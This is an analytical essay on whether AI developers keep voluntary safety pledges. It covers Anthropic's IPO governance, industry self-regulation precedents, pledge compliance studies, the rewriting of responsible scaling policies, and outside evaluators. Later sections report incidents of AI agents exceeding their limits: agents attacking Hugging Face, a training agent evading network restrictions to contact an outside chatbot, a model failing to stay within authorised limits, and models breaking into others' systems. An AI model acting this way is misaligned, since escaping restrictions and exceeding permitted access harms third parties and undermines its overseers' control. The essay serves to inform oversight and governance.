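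New shareholders have almost no votes to apply business pressure with. The seven co-founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. The founders could not have kept control without this share, since Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that selling more ordinary shares doesn't dilute the founders' vote. The arrangement also makes a hostile takeover much harder.

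But the founders gain power over the trust as well as over investors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust can resist outside shareholders but not the founders if they change their minds together. For now, a partner should judge Anthropic's promises largely by what it knows about the seven founders.

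The founders in the group will eventually leave. If fewer than three remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Ordinary shareholders would need more than one annual election to replace all the directors they elect, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

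Money may influence Anthropic more than votes do. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion is due within a year, roughly what the company would earn in that time at its third-quarter rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a related private sale raised about $105 billion more. It could therefore pay for a delay of several months, which supports Amodei's claim that the listing strengthened its position. But the other $825 billion or so is due later, and if a delay lasted long enough to lose major customers to a rival, Anthropic could find those bills very hard to pay and would be more tempted to break a promise.

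Employees will feel some of this pressure directly, because they can now see every day in the share price how a delay affects their savings. OpenAI's staff had a similar interest in 2023. But Anthropic's employees can start to sell their shares, and those who have already sold have less to lose from a pause.

The listing also gives more people the right to sue. Before it, only shareholders who owned 2% of the company, worth about $22 billion at the offer price, could sue over the balance between profit and public purpose. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. Investors can also sue if a company misleads them about something that affects the share price. But they can recover only their own losses, so they would recover nothing for a false safety statement that never moved the price. Courts also often dismiss claims based on vague statements of good intentions.

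Amodei's promise is rather vague in this sense, because he named no test that a model has to pass. Thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own. The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic will finish its own safety checks before each release. Anthropic has at least warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this purpose. The shares opened at $111.50, well above the offer price of $83, so any such discount was too small to spoil the sale. Investors may also doubt that Anthropic will ever give up much profit.

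### What happened to two voluntary programmes

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The industry's trade association required every member to adopt principles and six codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. In its first decade the programme had no independent audits or real penalties, and the association expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

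King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership reduced pollution. American plants have to report their toxic chemical releases to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and calculated whether a plant polluted more or less than its size and industry would predict. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Members may have differed from other firms in ways the data didn't capture, so the study doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. But it doesn't support the idea that a public promise and peer pressure were enough.

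Two later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a similar problem with pollution. Toxic air pollution from members' plants was about 16% higher than from comparable plants outside the programme, but accidents were roughly two-thirds less likely, possibly because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI developers might likewise keep promises to secure their own systems much better than promises that mainly protect the public. The chemical association added independent certification in the 2000s, which implies that it no longer thought members' own reports were enough.

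The Net-Zero Banking Alliance asked more of its members and lasted only four years. A UN agency hosted the alliance, which began in April 2021 with 43 banks and grew to about 140. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets, usually for 2030, within 18 months of joining. They chose their own methods within common guidelines.

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had also left by 7 January, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. Republican officials had been attacking the alliance for years. They argued that it was a boycott of energy companies and might break competition law, and Texas threatened to exclude members from work on its public bonds. All six banks faced this threat, so each may have left because of it rather than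 because the others were leaving.

The later departures look more like contagion. The largest Canadian banks left in January 2025, and several Japanese banks soon afterwards. In April the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's central temperature goal, but HSBC still left in July and Barclays in August. Barclays explained that with most global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". This is almost exactly the reasoning in the threshold example. The alliance suspended its work later that month, and in October its members voted to close it, leaving only its guidance in place.

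Most of the American banks said they would keep their own climate targets, though Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 goal within about two months. The public may not have lost much. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) studied loans across Europe and found that banks with net-zero commitments did not cut lending to polluting industries any more than other banks did, although the commitments improved their environmental ratings. The alliance thus had little effect on lending, but membership was still too politically risky for the alliance to survive.

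Responsible Care probably lasted longer than the banks' climate alliance partly because a company that refused it lost the trade association's other services, such as lobbying. A bank could leave the alliance and lose almost nothing. AI developers can likewise abandon the pledges they have made so far without losing access to anything they need.

The banks' legal fear also applies to AI companies. States can limit their navies together without asking a court, but competitors that agree to limit output may be breaking competition law. Agreeing on a shared method for testing models is fairly safe, but a promise among rivals to delay their next models is much riskier because customers would have fewer products to choose from. Officials can also use the law for political ends. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted, and the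 Justice Department opened a competition inquiry within weeks. It dropped the inquiry five months later, but a company deciding whether to join a pledge has to consider the burden of an investigation even if it would win.

### Elections, ratification and democratic partners

A new chief executive inherits the contracts that the last one signed, but a new president is much freer and can, for example, revoke a predecessor's executive order on the first day. Ratification slows such reversals somewhat. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so it usually has backers in both parties, which gives partners some indication of how the next government will see it. But a president can still leave a ratified treaty. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without asking the Senate again.

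Researchers disagree about whether democracies are more reliable partners than other states. Voters might punish a leader who breaks a promise, but they can also elect someone who never supported it. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, compared what allies did in wars between 1816 and 1944 with the specific terms of their treaties. Democracies were less likely to break those terms, and major powers were more likely to. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) found nearly the opposite in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*: democratic allies were less likely to join the fighting. Part of the difference may come from what the studies counted, since many alliances allow members to stay out of some wars without breaking the treaty.

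Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) found in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* that autocracies became more likely to break their alliances when a new leader depended on different groups of supporters, while democracies showed little change. This is somewhat reassuring about whether American commitments would survive elections. However, alliances are unusually valuable promises that large parts of a government work to maintain. American participation in Kyoto and the Iran deal had much weaker support at home and did not survive a change of president. An AI agreement would probably be closer to those two in its first years, before officials, companies and the armed forces had built their plans around it.

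### What the home government allows

Amodei may be unable to keep his promise not to bend to political pressure. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. These laws are meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of government systems. The founders' special share and the trust do not protect the company from such measures, because both were designed to resist investors.

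A home government can also forbid what a company has promised abroad. If an American developer agreed to let foreign inspectors examine its most capable model, the US government could block the visit through export controls or classify some of what they wanted to see. China's government has at least as much control over Zhipu, the Chinese signatory of the Seoul pledge. Companies can refuse a minister's request, as Anthropic did, but they are legally required to obey a valid order.

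States also depend on companies to keep their promises. After the United States left the Iran deal, the European Union forbade European companies to comply with the restored American sanctions. The French oil company Total abandoned its Iranian gas project anyway, because it needed American banks and investors. European governments had promised Iran trade that only companies could supply, and those companies feared the American government more than the European Union.

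A foreign government that wants to rely on an AI company's promise therefore also needs the company's home government to pledge publicly not to obstruct the promised conduct or, ideally, to require it by law. Without either, the company can promise only what its government continues to permit.

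## How far AI companies have kept their joint pledges

The White House commitments of 2023 are the oldest joint safety pledge by AI companies, and no law enforced them, so they give the longest record of what companies do when they can break a promise without penalty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses (red-teaming). A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met.

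The companies scored about 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed about a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%.

### What a zero means

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. According to the study's abstract, companies averaged 17% on this commitment and eleven scored zero. The average in the detailed results is 23%, because Palantir, a data-analysis company that the main text lists among the eleven, has full marks there. Either average is the lowest for any commitment.

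A score of zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might reasonably keep its security private to avoid helping thieves. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies protect their model weights well, and that 40% of those publish evidence of it, compared with 10% of the others. If a company published nothing, the chance that it protects its weights well would fall from 50% to 40%. Silence is therefore a slightly bad sign, but much weaker evidence than a known breach.

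Secrecy is only a partial excuse, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points for model-weight security. The other companies could probably have said more.

The scoring can also be too generous. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got full marks for bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, reported that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models and that Microsoft's excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The companies may have widened their programmes by the end of 2024,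 or the scoring may have been lenient. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted by Transformer, said the promise was so vague that even a bounty with many exclusions arguably met it.

The vague wording made scoring difficult too. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, which the whole team then settled by discussion. Some companies might score lower today, since developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

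Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the pledge had changed a company's behaviour. The researchers' automated search covered actions from the start of 2023, six months before any company signed, so a company could earn points for work it had done before signing. The researchers also didn't score any companies that had refused to sign. King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with non-members, but nobody has made a similar comparison for the White House commitments.

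### Did later signatories do worse?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so signing two months earlier probably explains little of the gap. A coalition may grow by taking in weaker members, because companies that already do what a pledge requires can sign first with almost no extra effort, and others then join for the good publicity.

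Wang and colleagues suggest that the pledge simply suited the first group's businesses better. Several later signatories mostly build products on other companies' models, and a company with no weights of its own has little reason to publish a plan for guarding them. If a poor fit were the whole explanation, the gap should disappear on promises that any AI company could keep. The study's company scores give these averages for four commitments:

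| Commitment | July 2023 group | September 2023 group |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting on models | 76% | 61% |
| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% |
| Security of model weights | 38% | 13%, or zero without Palantir's disputed points |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 71% | 6% |

The gap is smallest on public reporting, which suits almost any company with a model, so how well a pledge suits a company probably matters. But the gap is widest on rewards for reporting flaws, which any software company can offer. Salesforce, for example, already ran a bug bounty but didn't say that it covered its AI systems. Some later signatories therefore seem to have done less than they could.

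Signing early didn't guarantee a good score either. Inflection signed in July 2023 and scored 37%, about the same as the weakest companies in the September group. The other six early signatories were all among the leading developers and were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The study therefore can't separate the effect of signing early from the effects of the association's help or of being a leading developer.

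A prospective partner should therefore be wary of judging a pledge by its number of signatories. Later signatories add little restraint if they have no dangerous models to hold back.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, a pledge that is much easier to check. Days after the summit, a watchdog called The Midas Project said in a press release that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). This was a strict test, since Meta had published a framework by then and xAI a draft.

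The latest full count comes from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that the non-profit keeps up to date. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. An earlier version of the list had 11, and Nvidia's is the only one added since. The other eight signatories were the six original ones missing from METR's survey, including Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu, and two companies that joined later, 01.AI and MiniMax. Of these eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as the promised document.

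In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) repeated the count of eight companies without frameworks at a conference in June 2026. They note that the eight include all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. If the missing frameworks had been spread at random across the 20 companies, all three Chinese companies would lack one only about 5% of the time, so working in China probably made some difference. Chinese developers may have paid more attention to promises at home, where 17 companies signed separate safety commitments in December 2024. But a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluations.

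The four companies that joined after Seoul did about as well as the original signatories. Two of the four have published frameworks, compared with ten of the original 16. The UK government added new signatories to its official list in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The newcomers could hardly have met the deadline, but 01.AI and MiniMax still had no framework ten months later. Four companies are too few to show whether later signatories did worse.

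A company that hasn't published a safety framework may still take precautions. Mistral has signed the EU Code of Practice, which requires a framework for the most capable models, so it may have one that it hasn't published. However, Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, said in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was a real precaution, but without a published threshold, outsiders couldn't tell what test result would have made the company wait longer.

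Zhipu's missing framework probably matters more than Inflection's, because Zhipu's models are now close to the best American models at finding and exploiting security flaws. An American developer that holds back a dangerous hacking model needs to know whether Zhipu would do the same.

A company can publish a framework without keeping the rest of the Seoul pledge, on risk thresholds and holding back dangerous models. METR's December 2025 survey shows how many of the 12 frameworks included each part.

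| What the framework contains | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| All three | 6 |

The six companies with all three were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. So although 60% of the signatories published a framework, at most 30% ever published one with all the main parts of the promise. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

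Future counts of published safety frameworks will be weaker evidence of whether companies keep voluntary promises. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, so a new one may show only that the developer is obeying the law.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Some of the best-known disputes concern promises that a single company made. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to lead this work. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had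 repeatedly turned down its requests.

OpenAI told a group of US senators that summer that it was still keeping the promise, which it said had always covered safety work across the whole company. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement described the goal as controlling superhuman AI, whereas "safety work" could also include stopping current products from giving harmful answers. OpenAI would have done much of that anyway to keep its customers.

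The promise was also less demanding than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding anything it bought later. If OpenAI's total has since grown tenfold, that amount is only 2% of the new total. It is unclear whether OpenAI meant 20% in each of the four years or 20% spread over all four, which would average 5% a year.

OpenAI has published no figures that would show whether it is keeping its promise, and the four years don't end until July 2027. The team probably got much less than its members expected, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI broke its promise. Outsiders could check if OpenAI had published a yearly total and said which work counted.

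### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. It published a short card about three weeks later and more detail in late April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments.

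Google had said in April that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. After the letter, Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. But according to Google, the institute received the model only after its public release.

Google probably kept to the wording of the Seoul pledge but defeated much of its purpose. Companies that signed it promised to be open about their safety work and to explain what part outsiders play in testing, but it sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The "experimental" label is a weaker defence, because Google let anyone use the model free of charge within days. If a company can delay its report by choosing a label, the public may learn about a model's risks only after millions of people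 have started using it.

### Which promises companies kept

Companies were much more likely to keep a White House promise when it required little of them and helped their business. The table shows for how many of the 16 companies Wang and colleagues found adequate public evidence that the company kept each promise.

| Promise | Companies |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum on AI safety | 16 |
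| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Carry out internal red-teaming | 7 |
| Report the results of safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team for every risk the pledge lists | 2 |
| Share non-public risk information with the government | 2 |

The first and fifth rows make the most informative comparison because a company can report a model's abilities and its safety results in the same document, where outsiders can see both equally easily. All 16 companies described the abilities, which help sell the model, but only five reported safety evaluations, which may put customers off. So companies don't seem to keep a promise just because it is easy to check. Some of the other 11 may have had no results to report because they hadn't run the tests.

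Joining a forum took little effort, and every company earned the point for doing so by belonging to a consortium run by a US government agency. Only seven belonged to a forum that the researchers were confident shared information about risks.

A prospective partner should give most weight to the promises that few companies kept. Only OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute direct access to their models, and only they red-teamed for every listed risk. This is some evidence that they took the pledge more seriously than the others, although both also gain from being trusted by governments that buy AI. If all six companies in the White House Accord name an auditor by the end of December 2026, a partner will learn little about any of them, because naming one is easy and failing to would be embarrassing. A partner would learn more from what the auditors can see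 and whether the companies publish findings that make them look bad.

OpenAI's record also shows why one overall score can mislead. It scored highest on commitments that mostly require testing and disclosure, but its most serious dispute was over computing power that it could otherwise have used to build products. None of the study's 30 indicators measures whether a company has ever delayed or withheld a model for safety reasons, so a company could score 100% without ever having given up a profitable release.

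## Promises to pause AI development and the response of rivals

A promise to pause is harder for an AI company to keep than a promise to test or report, because a pause gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic made the best-known such promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first safety framework from any developer. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since, and in February 2026 it dropped the general promise to pause. By that autumn it was calling for the whole industry to slow down and was delaying one of its own models.

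### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out levels of model capability and the safeguards each level required. If the company couldn't have those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and release. Anthropic later called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund quote this description and the escape clause Anthropic placed in a footnote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI.

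The first escape clause allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have qualified.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover competitors that were merely careless. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, or was "on track to imminently pass" one. Anthropic said that if it used the clause, it would also press the US government to regulate the risk.

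The same revision loosened other parts of the policy, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would now trigger only more testing and faster preparation, instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic also extended the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six. It nevertheless said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

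In May 2025, Anthropic made a smaller change that looks worse because of its timing. It changed its security standard to require protection against theft by fewer kinds of insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic divided its safeguards into two sets. It would adopt the first whatever its rivals did, including its existing protections against the use of Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. It recommended the second, more demanding set to the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This set includes security strong enough to stop governments stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic had previously planned to achieve on its own.

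Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in some circumstances. It currently defines such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into a single year.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
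| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One is close and has weak safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell | No delay |

If Anthropic knew everything about its rivals, the 2024 and 2026 versions of its policy would often lead to the same decision, since both let it go ahead when a careless rival is close. They differ most when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if rivals did less, but now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals do more.

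Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic has three close rivals, all with strong safeguards, and an 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, independently of the others. It would have a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of obtaining such evidence about all three. In the other 49% of cases, the new policy would let Anthropic go ahead even though no rival had done anything wrong. Under the old policy, it would have had to wait unless it had reason to think that a rival was careless.

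### The dispute over the revision

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic said it would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

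Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Version 3.0 doesn't remove this defect, because Anthropic still decides whether a model is "highly capable", and that decision can still lead to a delay or an outside review. Karnofsky added that the highest security standard was not currently achievable and that sufficient regulation didn't look likely.

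Critics complained that Anthropic and its staff had presented the promise to pause as binding. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in an essay called *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*. A reader of that title would not have expected the pause to depend on what competitors did. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

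Anthropic had always left itself a way out in the footnote, so anyone who had read it closely learned fairly little from the revision. The revision was more informative for people who had relied on the company's public account, and they now have reason to read the footnotes of its next promise.

Williams and Freund were "rather negative" at first but became more positive. They say Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and explained why. They prefer the last option. They like the regular Risk Reports that version 3.0 introduced, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

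Anthropic could also have kept the pause as its default and let an independent body decide whether a rival's conduct justified an exception. Williams and Freund suggest other promises that would not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before releasing a very capable model. They also write that the revision gave up a way to warn governments credibly, by stopping work and losing money. A Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable but defends the release anyway is unlikely to have the same effect.

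The timing of the revision counts both for and against Anthropic. It changed the policy openly, before any model's abilities required it to either pause or break its promise. But it also dropped a promise to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in Tech Trenches, a personal newsletter critical of the company. Claude may not have crossed the old threshold, since leading some of the work is not the same as replacing a researcher, but Anthropic removed the threshold shortly before it might have mattered.

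Anthropic seems to have followed the new reporting rules so far. It published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, and outside organisations have reviewed at least parts of them. Following the rules takes staff time but doesn't require the company to give up a release.

### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

Eleven other companies have published similar frameworks. OpenAI's first version came in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024, days before the Seoul pledge. Most of the other nine appeared around the Seoul deadline in February 2025. Williams and Freund say many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so imitation probably influenced what they wrote. The joint deadline better explains when they published.

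Some companies then made their safeguards depend on what others did.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a rival nears a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its use of some safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
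| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its general promise to pause |

Before using its clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

In March 2026 Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Four months later, the Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Anthropic's revision can't have led Google DeepMind and OpenAI to weaken theirs, because they had added the relevant clauses about a year earlier.

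Google DeepMind and OpenAI may have copied the wider escape clause that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, four months before Google DeepMind's change and six months before OpenAI's. But all three companies also faced a new competitor after January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Any developer might then have wanted an exemption from its promises in case a less careful rival caught up. OpenAI's clause, unlike Anthropic's, applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, which is weak evidence that OpenAI did not simply copy Anthropic.

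Meta's retreat is harder to date. In February 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce, and it retreated from that promise at some point in the 17 months before the reviewers reported. If it did so after February 2026, either Anthropic's example or Meta's own efforts to catch up with the leading developers could explain the change. The evidence for imitation would be stronger if a company whose competitive position had not changed had cited Anthropic when it loosened its promise.

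AI companies weakened their safety promises more because of shared competitive pressure than because of imitation. Anthropic's revision probably made it easier for others to defend weaker promises, but two of its closest rivals had already made their own safeguards conditional.

### Pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI slowed some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models, which it was preparing for release. This kind of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

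On 20 September an agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training for several weeks that summer, after its models broke into other organisations' systems.

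In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That is plausible, and shelving a finished model is stronger evidence of restraint than publishing a framework. But OpenAI had not promised these particular pauses in advance. It acted after visible failures, when investigators and customers were already asking questions. It also said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves the decision about when to resume to OpenAI.

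On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the whole industry slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to its work.
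- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would have depended on its rivals, and Amodei did not propose to stop training models in the meantime.

Sam Altman replied the same day that independent evaluators were a great idea and "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). This is the clearest case of one AI company copying another's promise, because Altman was answering Amodei directly. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier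 Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Musk's reply contained no policy, so he made no promise that he could later break.

### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic took 33 days to act on its promise. On 15 October it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access. OpenAI took 65 days, announcing agreements on 16 November with METR and three other organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers.

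| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have | Agreed questions, models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is technically hard to provide, a security risk or commercially sensitive |
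| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential evidence |
| Right to object | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how the limits affected its conclusions |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the details of METR's access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's team and the length of its stay, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists most of the limits on what the team can see.

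OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. When an employee reveals something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms don't meet Altman's promise of employee-like access. He points out that OpenAI presented the scheme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He also thinks that Goodfire, one of the four organisations, will in effect do contract work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

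Mowshowitz seems right about the access, since an employee isn't normally limited to a few agreed questions for four months. But Altman set no deadline, and the title of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* suggests that more will follow. So far OpenAI has partly kept the promise. If the pilots end and nothing broader replaces them, OpenAI will have broken the promise.

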